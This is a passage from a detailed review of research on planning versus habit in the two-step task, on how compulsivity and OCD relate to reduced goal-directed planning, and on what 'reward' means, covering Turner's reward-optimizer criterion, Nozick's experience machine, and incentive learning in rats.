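The demand on working memory also changes with practice. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) had two groups do the two-step task while remembering numbers. For the 22 people who did both tasks from the first day, w was 0.12 lower on that day when they had numbers to remember. Another 23 people practised the two-step task alone for two days, and when the numbers were added on the third, they made no detectable difference to w. Planning apparently now took little enough effort to do alongside another task. Or these people may have begun to work out their next choice at the end of each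 trial and store the answer, so that they only had to look up a value when choosing.

### Learning when to plan

In the experiments so far, people could see or feel what had changed. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn how useful planning was without any cue. They gave 140 students 125 preparatory trials of the task with two pairs of spaceships. For half of the students, the pair changed on 80% of trials, so applying what they had learned to the other pair often helped. For the rest, the same pair came back on 80% of trials, so repeating a choice that had just been rewarded worked nearly as well as planning. Nobody told the students about the pattern, and their course credit did not depend on their score.

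Everyone then did another 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time. The students who were used to frequent changes had a mean w of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the others. The researchers conclude that people learn from experience which kind of control suits their surroundings.

Practice may simply have made the first group better at planning, without teaching them anything about its value. That group had about 100 opportunities to practise carrying information from one pair to the other, while the second group had about 25. The effect was also moderate in size and appeared only in the fitted model. A direct analysis of when students repeated their choices found no reliable difference between the groups.

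### Has anyone measured the cost?

The theory depends on planning having some drawback, and there is independent evidence that mental effort is unpleasant. In experiments without a two-step task, people who can choose between an easier and a harder mental task strongly prefer the easier one, but will take the harder one if it pays enough. It is reasonable to expect planning to be unpleasant too.

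But none of the experiments described here measured how demanding a particular person finds planning and used that to predict the person's w. In the 2018 experiments, Kool and colleagues inferred that planning was more demanding from the fact that people planned less. It would be circular to then explain the reduced planning by saying that planning was more demanding. If we can choose how demanding planning is for each person, we can make the theory fit nearly any w in a task where planning earns more reward. We would just assume that someone with a w of 0.2 finds planning very tiring and that someone with a w of 0.9 hardly minds it.

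One solution is to measure the burden of planning by the time it takes. Keramati and colleagues proposed in 2011 that this burden is the reward a person could have earned in that time. If someone earns 10 points a minute and planning takes two extra seconds, they lose a third of a point. An experimenter can measure the earning rate and the extra time without looking at w. In the first and third of the 2018 experiments, however, a quick answer did not bring the next trial any sooner, because the chosen ship stayed on the screen until the time limit. Planning therefore took no time away from earning, but people still planned less when it was harder. Either they dislike the effort itself, or they treat time as valuable out of habit even when they can't save any.

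Researchers can also use response times as a rough measure of effort, assuming that people who take longer are processing more information. Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*, tried this with 23 people who had played the magic-carpet version. Their model explained how long people took over the second choice but not the first, which is the only one that involves planning in this task, so response times do not yet provide an independent measure of planning effort. The researchers blame the design of the task more than their idea of effort, and they suggest changes to isolate effort better.

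The brain-imaging work on instructions suggests that planning takes less effort once people understand the task. If so, the effort needed for each step of planning also can't be fixed.

### Calculation or reinforcement?

*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* attributes the effect of stakes to "on-line cost-benefit analysis". If this were a literal calculation, a person would have to plan in order to know exactly what planning would gain, which would take the effort they were hoping to save. They would also need another calculation to decide whether the first was worthwhile, and so on.

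Kool and colleagues avoid the regress by proposing that people learn the value of each kind of control, much as a model-free learner learns the value of an action. If a participant plans on a high-stakes trial and wins 40 points, the learned value of planning on high-stakes trials goes up. After enough such trials, the person plans whenever the high-stakes sign appears, without comparing anything. In the original task, planning wins no more points than relying on cached values, so its learned value never becomes higher.

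Reinforcement could therefore explain the stakes results as well as calculation does. The two explanations differ at the start of a session. Someone who calculates should plan more on the first high-stakes trial, while someone who learns from reinforcement would need some experience first, unless they already had a suitable habit. The reported weights cover whole sessions, so they can't separate the two explanations. If the results of Held and colleagues reflect more than practice, they fit the learning explanation better, because the students had no sign or instruction on which to base a calculation.

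The difference matters for the claim that people maximise reward. If people learn when to plan, reward has shaped how they decide as well as what they choose, and they can seem to have calculated whether planning was worthwhile when they had not. They could then keep planning, or keep not planning, after the payoffs had changed.

### Results that count against the theory

In the strictest theory of sensible arbitration, before each choice people compare the gain from planning with the effort it requires. They should therefore plan most when model-based and model-free control would lead to different actions, because planning wastes effort when both would lead to the same one. In *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, Lei and Solway (2022) expected to find this pattern. They analysed the choices and response times of about 550 people in four datasets, including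 the one from the redesigned task.

Lei and Solway found nearly the opposite. The further apart the two controllers' values were, the less influence planning had, whether or not the controllers favoured different actions. Planning had more influence when they did favour different actions, but this effect was weaker. The interpretation isn't settled, because on trials where the controllers favour different actions, each also tends to assign the options very different values, and Lei and Solway could not fully separate the two effects. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people make a fresh comparison before every choice. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people learn how much planning increases their reward in a task overall.

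That weaker version has trouble explaining why people plan a fair amount in the original task, where planning earns them no extra money. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* offers two explanations. People may assume that planning helps because it usually does in everyday life, or they may think the experimenters expect them to use the transitions they were taught at length. Both are plausible, but both assumptions should weaken with experience. In the three-day experiment by Economides and colleagues, which had the same transition odds and a similar payoff scheme, the 22 people who did both tasks every day also had stretches of the two-step task with no numbers to remember. They planned more in those stretches on the second and third days than on the first. Practice may have made planning easier, which would explain why it did not decline, but not why people did more of it when it presumably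 still earned them next to nothing.

The story instructions raise the same problem, because people who heard them planned far more than usual although the payoffs had not changed. A supporter of the theory can reply that a good story makes planning easier, but that would mean people's understanding of the task has so far affected w more than any difference in reward.

A fair test would measure how much reward each person would give up to avoid mental effort in one task, and use that to predict how much they plan in another. If the measure predicted nothing, that would count heavily against the theory. It would also count against the theory if people kept making a real effort to plan after days of evidence that planning gained them nothing. The general idea of resource-rational thinking would be harder to refute. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* treats it as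 a framework for building theories and suggests reading earlier proposals about mental control as approximations to it, so a failed prediction can count against one approximation without refuting the framework.

### What a low w says about maximising reward

The best-supported finding in this research is that, in the original task, a person with a w of 0 can expect practically the same number of coins as a person with a w of 1. If planning takes any effort, the person with a w of 0 is better off. A person's w in the original task is therefore no evidence of whether they maximise reward.

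The redesigned task is more informative, because participants with a low w do lose money in it. But they lose at most about 42 cents in a session, and might reasonably prefer to think less. That counts as maximising only if the comfort of not thinking is part of the reward, and we can't tell from the choices alone whether it is.

The original task can still reveal stable differences between people. People with better working memory tend to plan more, and adults plan more than children. Since the task offers almost no incentive either way, *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* suggests that w may reflect what people have come to expect from planning in the rest of their lives. A group with a low average w might find planning harder, expect less from it, or understand the task less well, and its members could still earn as much as anyone else.

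## Compulsive symptoms and reduced planning

Psychiatrists became interested in planning scores because some of their patients seem unable to act on their own aims. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may keep washing their hands even though they accept that their hands are clean and want to stop. This looks much like the behaviour of an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

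*Compulsivity in Alcohol Use Disorder and Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* outlines two theories of compulsive behaviour. In the older theory, compulsions are goal-directed: the person washes to make a feared outcome less likely, and the problem is how they value the alternatives. The newer theory treats OCD as a disorder of habit learning, partly on the evidence that the brain circuits involved in OCD overlap with those involved in habits. The standard American diagnostic manual is closer to the older theory. It describes compulsions as aiming to reduce distress or prevent a dreaded event, but as either having no realistic connection with that event or being clearly excessive (summarised in Guo, Neo and McNaughton, 2026, *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*).

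The two-step task seemed to offer a test of the habit theory. If the theory is right, compulsive people should have low planning scores, high repetition scores, or both.

### Comparing patients with healthy volunteers

Voon, Derbyshire and colleagues (2014), in *Disorders of compulsivity*, gave the task to several groups of patients and to healthy volunteers of similar age. The mixing weight w was lower than in the volunteers for 32 people with OCD, 31 obese people with binge eating disorder and 23 people who had recently given up methamphetamine, but not for 31 obese people who did not binge or 30 people who had given up alcohol. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Disorders of compulsivity*, used a three-stage task and found less planning both in 30 people with OCD and in 19 with alcohol use disorder. With groups this small, the different results for alcohol may be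 due to chance.

Voon and colleagues described their result as a bias towards learning habits, but a low w can't show that. In the hybrid model, planned values influence a choice with a strength of β × w, and cached values with a strength of β × (1 − w). If β is 5 and w is 0.4, these strengths are 2 and 3. If an illness halves the strength of planning and changes nothing else, they become 1 and 3, and w falls to 0.25. The share of cached values rises from 60% to 75%, although their strength hasn't changed.

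### Two large online samples

Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, suspected that grouping people by diagnosis obscured the link between compulsive symptoms and weak goal-directed control. Other researchers had also found weak goal-directed control in social anxiety disorder and schizophrenia, and most people with OCD meet the criteria for another disorder at some point in their lives. So Gillan and colleagues recruited members of the public through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and measured their symptoms on continuous scales.

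The first 548 participants did the two-step task, a short IQ test, and questionnaires about OCD symptoms, depression and anxiety. Each additional standard deviation in OCD score was associated with a 14% lower planning score, after adjusting for age, gender and IQ. Depression and anxiety had no detectable association with planning. The OCD result was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it was not significant when the researchers fitted the full learning model instead of the regression.

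They then recruited another 1,413 people, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of that size, and gave them nine questionnaires. Planning scores were again lower in people with more OCD symptoms, and also in people who reported more symptoms of eating disorders, more alcohol problems or more impulsive behaviour. Planning scores were not significantly related to depression, trait anxiety, social anxiety, apathy or schizotypy (a tendency toward unusual beliefs and experiences).

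Many of the questionnaires overlap. The depression and anxiety totals, for example, had a correlation of 0.81. Gillan and colleagues therefore ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. The analysis used no results from the task. It reduced 209 questions to three dimensions, which they named "Anxious-Depression", "Compulsive Behavior and Intrusive Thought" and "Social Withdrawal". The compulsive dimension drew mainly on the questions about OCD, eating and alcohol, and included unwanted thoughts as well as repeated actions.

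People's planning scores were 17% lower for each standard deviation higher they scored on the compulsive dimension. No single questionnaire predicted as large a difference. The relationship was about as steep among people with mild symptoms as among people with severe ones. Neither of the other dimensions predicted lower planning.

The repetition score was unrelated to any of the questionnaires. The researchers had expected this because they doubt that the score measures slowly acquired habits. The 2016 study therefore found weaker planning in compulsive people, but did not find that rewards influenced their next choice more strongly. Weak planning could still let habits of ordinary strength control behaviour. In an experiment that Gillan, Otto and colleagues published in 2015, people with low planning scores were more likely to keep responding for a devalued outcome. The two-step task can't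 show whether compulsive people's habits are also stronger than other people's.

### How small the effect is

A 17% reduction is small compared with how much planning scores vary between people, so it is a poor guide to any one person's planning. *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning* (Donegan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports an average planning score of 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.33, on a smartphone version of the task. A 17% drop from that average is about 0.04, or 0.13 of a standard deviation.

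Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology*, pooled planning data from 4,990 people in five datasets, including the 1,413 from 2016. The link between compulsivity and planning had a Cohen's f² (the variation that a factor explains divided by the variation left unexplained) of 0.014, which the researchers class as very small. This is about 1.4% of the variation between people, or a correlation of −0.12. If two people are picked at random, the more compulsive one will have the lower planning score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

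Fox and colleagues tested whether the effect is small because the 2016 dimension groups the symptoms badly. They generated 7,665 alternative dimensions from every combination of the nine questionnaires. The original ranked ninth, and the best one was barely better (0.012 against 0.011 in that analysis). Regrouping the same questions evidently won't strengthen the effect much, though better questions might.

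### Symptoms and diagnoses

Members of the public with a few compulsive traits may differ from psychiatric patients. Gillan, Kalanthroff and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity*, therefore studied 285 patients diagnosed by telephone interview: 111 with OCD, 82 with generalised anxiety disorder, and 92 with both. Patients with anxiety alone were a useful comparison group because they also worry a great deal and are distressed by it, but their disorder does not involve compulsions.

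Patients who reported more compulsive behaviour planned less, whichever diagnosis they had, but patients with an OCD diagnosis did not plan significantly less than those without one. When the researchers put diagnosis and compulsivity into the same analysis, the effect of compulsivity stayed about the same and the effect of diagnosis almost vanished. Obsessive thoughts, which the factor analysis separated from compulsive acts this time, had no detectable relationship with planning. The researchers retested 110 of the patients, on average more than a year later, and found the link with compulsivity again.

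The study had no healthy comparison group, so its result doesn't conflict with Voon's finding that people with OCD plan less than healthy people. Anxious patients might also plan less.

The same patients also took a test of abstract reasoning and a card-sorting test, in which they had to work out a hidden rule that changed from time to time. More compulsive patients did worse on both, so the problem isn't specific to planning. In the card-sorting test, they took longer to find the first rule and made more miscellaneous errors, but they did not make significantly more perseverative errors, which come from sticking to a rule after it has stopped working. The habit theory doesn't easily explain this, because perseverative errors are the ones that most resemble a habit.

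### Can the task measure a person's planning?

A score that changes a lot when the same person repeats the test can't correlate strongly with anything else. Donegan and colleagues cite earlier estimates of how well planning scores from the two-step task agree between sessions. In one study the correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.40. In another, the same choices gave correlations from −0.10 to 0.91, with a median of 0.45, depending on how the researchers analysed them.

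Measurement error must account for some of the weakness of the link with compulsivity. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the reliability is 0.45 for the planning score and 0.71 for self-reported OCD symptoms (the second figure is one that Gillan and colleagues quote in the 2016 paper), the corrected correlation is 0.12 / √(0.45 × 0.71), or about 0.21. Even with perfect measurement, compulsivity would explain only about 4% or 5% of the variation in planning.

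Donegan and colleagues tried to improve the measure by turning it into a game called Cannon Blast. The player aims a cannon at a diamond and draws a ball from one of two containers, one holding mostly purple balls and the other mostly pink. Each colour has its own chance of exploding before it reaches the diamond, and that chance drifts over time. More than 5,000 volunteers played the game on their phones. Among the 423 who played at least 400 rounds within a month, planning scores from the first 200 rounds and the next 200 had a test-retest reliability of 0.63, although most people left only a few days between the two sets. In 57 people who did both the game and the traditional task, scores on the two correlated at 0.40.

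The link with compulsivity also appeared in the game, among 1,451 players who had filled in the full questionnaires. Collecting more rounds from each player did little to strengthen it, because most of the signal was in the early rounds. If compulsive players were falling into habits as they practised, one might have expected a stronger link in the later rounds. More compulsive players also had lower repetition scores, so their choices depended less on the last reward in both of the ways that the task measures. This fits poorly with an overactive model-free system and better with something more general, such as paying less attention.

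### Intelligence and attention

People with higher IQs plan more, so the link between compulsivity and reduced planning could reflect differences in intelligence. The 2016 study adjusted for IQ, which makes this less likely, but a short online test measures IQ imperfectly, so the adjustment can't remove all of its influence. Age differences would tend to weaken the link, because older people in those samples planned less but reported fewer symptoms on all nine questionnaires.

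Inattention is a more serious worry. Most people report few washing or counting rituals, so someone who clicks through a questionnaire at random will appear unusually compulsive. If they also click through the task at random, their planning score will be near zero. Suppose 10% of participants do this and score two standard deviations above everyone else on compulsivity. With the average and spread of planning scores from Cannon Blast, they would produce a correlation of about −0.12, even if compulsivity and planning were unrelated in the other 90%. Depression questionnaires would be less vulnerable because middling answers are more common on them, so the lack of a link with depression doesn't rule out inattention.

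Two findings provide some evidence of such a problem. In the 2016 study, some of the impulsivity questions that best predicted low planning were about disliking puzzles or complex problems, and the researchers took the answers as a sign of how willing people were to engage with the task. In Cannon Blast, more compulsive players also hit the diamond less often, though hitting it takes aim and timing but no planning.

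Careless online participants probably don't explain the whole effect, but they could easily account for some of it in the online samples. The 2016 participants had to pass a short test on the rules before they could start, and the 2019 patients had all completed a diagnostic interview. The best evidence comes from *Compulsivity is linked to reduced adolescent development of goal-directed control*, in which Vaghi, Moutoussis and colleagues (2020) tested 569 healthy people aged 14 to 24 twice, about 18 months apart. They tested them in a laboratory, where there is less room for random clicking than on a website, and found correlations between compulsivity and planning of −0.11 and −0.18.

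Lack of motivation is another possible cause. Patzelt, Kool and colleagues (2019), in *Incentives boost model-based control across a range of severity on several psychiatric constructs*, found that larger monetary rewards increased planning whatever the severity of people's symptoms, on most of their measures. But Donegan and colleagues point out that the larger rewards did not change the link between compulsivity and reduced planning, as they might have if compulsive people had only lacked motivation.

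### Which comes first?

According to the habit theory, weak planning makes people vulnerable to compulsions. Vaghi and colleagues could test this because they followed the same people over time. Planning generally improved between the two visits, most in the youngest participants and less in people who had been more compulsive at the start. But people who had planned less at the start did not become more compulsive.

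Taken at face value, the results mean that compulsivity holds back the development of planning and that weak planning does not cause compulsivity. A teenager who spends hours on rituals may have less time and attention for anything else. However, if the planning score was less reliable than the compulsivity questionnaire, planning would have seemed less influential than it was, because noisy measures predict poorly. Changes in the two measures were also weakly negatively correlated, which neither starting level explained, and the researchers note that something unmeasured may drive both.

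Family studies suggest the opposite. Guo and colleagues report that cognitive inflexibility, a broader difficulty in adjusting to changed circumstances, persists in people who have recovered from OCD and also appears in their healthy parents, siblings and children. Rituals can't have caused it in relatives who have none. However, the relatives did different tasks from those used to measure planning, and inflexibility may not be the same as a low planning score.

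### Washing again while wishing to stop

A man comes home and washes his hands. He knows they are clean by any ordinary standard and wants to sit down to dinner, but he washes them again. His wish to stop is a poor guide to the reward signal, so it doesn't show that he is failing to maximise reward. A smoker may sincerely want to give up cigarettes even though every cigarette delivers a reward. Whether the washing counts against reward maximisation depends on what keeps it going.

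**A cached value or a habit.** Washing may once have brought relief, and the basin may now trigger it whatever he wants. This explains why washing feels like something that happens to him. It also fits the most detailed record of compulsions in daily life, *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues, 2026). For six weeks, 179 people with OCD-type compulsions, binge eating or compulsive phone checking answered questions three times a day. The time they spent on the compulsion was much more strongly associated with their urges (a standardised effect of 0.61) than with distressing thoughts (0.21) or anxiety (0.15). Urges also predicted compulsions five hours later, while distressing thoughts and anxiety did not. People spent more time on compulsions when they answered the questions more slowly than usual, as expected if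 habits take over when thinking is sluggish.

However, a cached value alone is unlikely to explain repeated washing if washing no longer brings any reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, a cached value of 1 would fall to 0.35 after ten unrewarded washes and to 0.04 after thirty. Teckentrup and colleagues mention an observational study in which people washed their hands between 7 and 38 times a day, so the value could be almost gone within a week. Either something still rewards the washing, at least occasionally, or the habit doesn't depend on a value, as in Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's theory, where every repetition strengthens the habit.

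The two-step task adds little support. Compulsive people don't have higher repetition scores, and in the 143 people from the daily-life study who also played Cannon Blast, planning scores were not detectably related to the time they spent on compulsions. That sample was far too small to settle the matter. Donegan and colleagues calculated that about 541 people are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.12.

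Perhaps the washing is still rewarding because it brings relief. Teckentrup and colleagues cite a study in which the urges of people with OCD rose before a mental ritual and fell within about a minute of completing it. The harms, such as cracked skin and a cold dinner, come later, and delayed consequences have less influence on learning, as Thorndike supposed with his slow puzzle boxes. Suppose relief has a value of 1, the later harms have a value of −3, and the man counts later harms at a fifth of their full value. Washing then has a net value of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so he washes. He also sincerely wishes he didn't, because he gives the harms their full weight when he considers his life as a whole.

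The daily-life results seem to count against this explanation, since anxiety was only weakly related to compulsions and did not fall after them. But the questions came five hours apart, so they would have missed relief that arrives within a minute. Washing may also relieve the unpleasant urge itself, in which case the strong link between urges and compulsions supports the relief explanation as much as the habit explanation. Relief does not easily explain why only some people develop rituals. Geana, Boisseau and colleagues (2026), in *OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty from Local Goals to Global Goals*, point out that most people with anxiety never develop compulsions, although they would presumably welcome relief too.

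**A wrong model.** The man may be planning perfectly well from a mistaken idea of the danger. Suppose that falling ill would be a thousand times as bad as washing again. If he believes that another wash cuts his chance of illness by one percentage point, he will expect a benefit ten times as large as the burden of washing. If the true reduction is one in a hundred thousand, the benefit is only a hundredth of the burden, and the same planning with an accurate model would lead him not to wash again.

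Geana and colleagues tested a subtler version of this idea, in which people with OCD learn individual facts normally but don't use them to update their broader beliefs. Twenty people with OCD and 20 healthy volunteers played a game in which cannons fired at them one after another. Each cannon's position gave a clue to the location of a hidden spaceship, and hitting the spaceship at the end was worth 60 times as much as any other hit. Both groups learned where each cannon was, but only the healthy volunteers used this to aim better at the start of each new cannon. Someone with this difficulty could learn that his hands are clean without feeling any safer from illness. The sample was small, though, and people with OCD rarely chose to move on early, so they saw fewer cannons and had fewer clues to the spaceship's location.

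Results from the two-step task are mixed on whether compulsive people plan less because they understand the task poorly. *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations of Task Structure*, an experiment with recordings of brain activity, traced their low planning scores to a poor representation of the task. When Castro-Rodrigues and Akam gave people no instructions, planning increased over three sessions in healthy volunteers but not in 46 people with OCD. After the task was explained, planning rose by a similar amount in both groups, as expected if the patients had lacked only a correct model of the task. But slower responses after rare transitions are a sign that a person knows the odds of each transition, and the supplementary material for *Modulation of Neural Correlates of Model-based Performance* reports no relationship between this slowing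 and compulsivity. In the game Cannon Blast, the screen shows the odds as eight balls of one colour and two of the other, and compulsive players still planned less.

A further difficulty is that the man says he knows his hands are clean. Perhaps the estimate that guides his washing differs from the one he would give if asked. The belief may also have come after the habit. In an experiment that Gillan and colleagues describe in the 2016 paper, people with OCD made up reasons afterwards for habitual responses. Someone who keeps feeling an urge to wash might conclude that he must be worried about germs.

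Exposure with response prevention, a standard therapy for OCD, should help under all three explanations, so its success doesn't show which one is right. In this therapy, patients face what they fear and refrain from the ritual. A patient with a wrong model would learn that no illness follows. A patient who washed for relief would learn that the distress fades without washing. A habit would weaken because the patient was now doing something else at the basin.

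The man at the basin refutes the idea that people always do what they judge best, but he is evidence against reward maximisation only if he keeps washing after it has stopped producing reward, which none of these studies has shown. If relief keeps him washing, he could be maximising reward over a short horizon. And if he washes because he wrongly believes it will protect his children from infection, he is pursuing their health rather than acting from habit or seeking a reward signal.

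## What "reward" means and how to test whether people pursue it

If the man at the basin washes for relief, it is tempting to say that he is pursuing reward. But relief is a feeling, and the reward signal that trains his brain may be something different. Writers on the subject use the word "reward" for at least four things:

- the payoff that an experimenter hands over, such as coins or points
- the reward signal that trains the learner
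- pleasure, or how good an outcome feels
- the attainment of a goal that the person has adopted, such as solving a puzzle or getting home

### One coin, four rewards

In the two-step task, all four normally occur together when a participant picks a blue option and a coin appears, and none occurs when a zero appears instead. The coin presumably triggers a reward signal, because it changes what the participant does next. It is also mildly pleasant to see, and it brings the participant closer to winning as many coins as possible, if that is their goal.

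Suppose four people each planned for only one thing, whether money, the signal, pleasure or success. They would all try to get back to the option that last paid, because it produced all four. We could not tell them apart by either score, and longer sessions would only make the same estimates more precise. Ordinary devaluation has a similar limitation, because a rat that has been put off cheese has probably lost the pleasure, the signal and the aim of eating it together.

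The four can differ more easily outside these experiments. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, use the game Ms. Pac-Man as an example. A program learning the game receives each score increase directly as its reward signal. A human player only sees a number change on the screen, and may care more about reaching the next level.

Pleasure and the reward signal are harder to separate, because most people learn to repeat what they enjoy. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reviews the evidence, concludes that dopamine produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning that follows, and proposes that it makes rewards, and the cues for them, attractive. The claim about learning conflicts with the view, which many modellers still hold, that dopamine carries prediction errors. But if the paper is right about pleasure, dopamine release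 and pleasure are distinct, and a person could seek either without seeking the other.

### Turner's pizza

To find out which of these things someone pursues, we need a choice where getting one means giving up another. Alex Turner, who developed the shard account with Pope, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. By "reward" he means the reward signal. The definition of a reward maximiser used here is based on his criterion.

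In Turner's example, someone goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers a reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. These might include the thought that it would be fun to see friends, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, and the routine of raising a slice to the mouth. None of these is about the reward signal, so strengthening them doesn't necessarily make the person want the signal. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the signal would have strengthened that thought too, and made them slightly more of a reward seeker. The test for reward seeking is whether the person would choose the signal without the pizza or the pizza without the signal.

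People can't be given exactly that choice, but Turner considers a similar one, between pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza. He concedes that most people would take the pleasure, unless they were very hungry and needed the calories. He notes that people would take the pizza if they simply steered towards futures in which they had eaten it. He concludes that people are usually at least weakly motivated by how things feel.

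This is a guess about what people would do, though a believable one. It also concerns pleasure, which Turner doubts is the same as a reward prediction error. Choosing the pleasure would therefore not show that someone was pursuing the reward signal.

The pizza case is also weak because the task is unclear. Most people who go out for pizza want to enjoy it, so the pleasure without the pizza would give them much of what they wanted. A better test would use a goal that isn't an experience. For example, a parent whose child is ill wants the child to recover. We can ask whether the parent would prefer a recovery they never hear about or the joy of a recovery that hasn't happened.

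Turner's criterion depends only on what the agent chooses, so an agent can meet it without representing reward. For example, a model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.5 might have two levers. The first has always brought pizza and a reward signal, and has a cached value of 1, but from today it brings only pizza. The second is new, has a cached value of 0, and brings only the signal. The learner starts by favouring the pizza lever. After it has pressed each lever twice, the cached values are 0.25 for the pizza lever and 0.75 for the signal lever, so it now favours the signal lever. By Turner's criterion it has become a reward optimiser, although it is still running the same simple algorithm.

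People who hear such an offer described, by contrast, have to imagine two outcomes they have never experienced. Their answers are evidence about planned choices, but little evidence about what they would come to do after experiencing both outcomes repeatedly.

### The experience machine

Philosophers have been asking people to make this kind of choice since 1974, when Robert Nozick described a machine that could give its user any experience they wanted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his revised version from 1989. Someone connected to the machine could feel that they were writing a great poem, or loving someone and being loved in return. They would forget that they had connected. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy would run the machines, and everyone else could use one too, so nobody would need to stay behind to help others. Nozick asked whether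 you would connect for the rest of your life.

He meant this as an argument against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a person's life go well or badly. It can also serve as a rough version of Turner's test. The machine would provide the pleasure and presumably the reward signal, since the brain would receive the same input as from a real success. Someone who wants only the pleasure or the signal should therefore connect, but there would be no poem, so someone who wants to have written one should not. The test is undemanding because people who refuse keep all the ordinary pleasures of their lives and give up only the extra ones.

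In two studies, most people preferred reality to Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's original scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven used a shorter version and found that 71% preferred reality.

#### The status quo objection

People may refuse simply because they don't want to leave the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine that their present life was a simulation and that they could leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when it was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it was that of a multi-millionaire artist in Monaco. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that attachment to the status quo and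 aversion to risk may explain the usual refusals.

The 54% is a fairer comparison with Weijers's 84% than the 13% is. Some discussions use the 13%, which makes the effect look enormous, but that figure represents three people out of 24, and their alternative to the machine was prison. The gap between 54% and 84% still suggests a substantial effect, although the two experiments used different groups of people and different wording.

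Leaving a simulated life could also mean losing everyone in it. Basil Smith argued that people may prefer to stay for this reason, and *Experience machine experiments* notes that such a preference could be rational. Smith tested a more varied group than De Brigard's students and stressed that leaving meant starting a new life in reality. About 71% chose to stay, compared with 59% in De Brigard's closest equivalent.

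Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo by asking students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half more. A small majority (55%) chose the machine. In an earlier version, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for such a stranger, compared with 48% of 93 when the stranger's past was not divided this way. That difference was just short of statistical significance. Weijers concluded that his new scenario provides no strong evidence for or against the theories of well-being that Nozick attacked.

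#### What a refusal shows

De Brigard's status quo objection undermines the inference that people who turn down a lifetime of bliss care about reality, but it helps the theory that people pursue pleasure less than it might seem. Someone who refuses because they are attached to their present life has still turned down the bliss. In the Monaco scenario, half of the people turned down reality and, presumably, a more luxurious life as well.

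The same is true of some answers that philosophers set aside. Weijers found that 34% of those who refused rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Those answers don't help with either question. But others wrote that they had responsibilities to other people, and one philosopher in a later study by Löhr said that a girlfriend would be sad. Such answers break Nozick's rules, because he wanted people to consider only their own good, but they are still relevant to what people pursue. A person who refuses bliss for a girlfriend's sake is apparently pursuing something else. These answers aren't conclusive, because, as Weijers warns, people's stated reasons may not be the real causes of their choices.

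Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill that increases pleasure without changing what a person perceives. The share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. Evidently many people want more pleasure when they don't have to give up the real world for it. Yet nearly half still refused, which is hard to explain if pleasure is all they want.

A defender of the pleasure theory can reply that refusals are also a way of seeking pleasure. Silverstein (2000) argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in contact with reality. But even if pleasure shaped that desire, the desire need not be for pleasure. A man may have become attached to his friends through years of pleasant company, and may now want them to be well even when he will never hear about it.

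A more modest reply is that people find the thought of connecting to the machine distressing, and refuse in order to avoid the distress. This is plausible for some people, just as some avoid the dentist although they would be better off going. So the experiments can't rule out that some people always choose whatever feels best at the moment of choosing. They are better evidence against the view that everyone chooses the future with the most pleasure in it. They provide almost no separate evidence about the reward signal, because the machine supplies signal and pleasure together.

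### When salt becomes attractive

All these tests treat an outcome's reward value as fixed, but the same outcome can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the state of the body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that warmth is more rewarding to someone who is cold, and that seawater tastes good to an animal short of sodium. Two groups of experiments with rats, which seem at first to contradict each other, show that this is a problem for theories of stored reward.

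#### Rats that had to taste first

In experiments by Dickinson and Dawson, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for a sugar solution and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty and tested them without giving them any food or drink. Only rats that had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty preferred the action that had produced the solution, though any thirsty rat ought to prefer it. Dickinson and Dawson called this incentive learning, meaning that an animal has to learn from direct experience what a reward is worth to it in a particular bodily state.

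Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same when rats became less thirsty. They trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured solution, then let half of them drink as much water as they liked before the test. Of the rats that drank, those that had previously tried the solution when they weren't thirsty pressed 40% as often as in their last training session, while those that had tried it only when thirsty pressed 107% as often.

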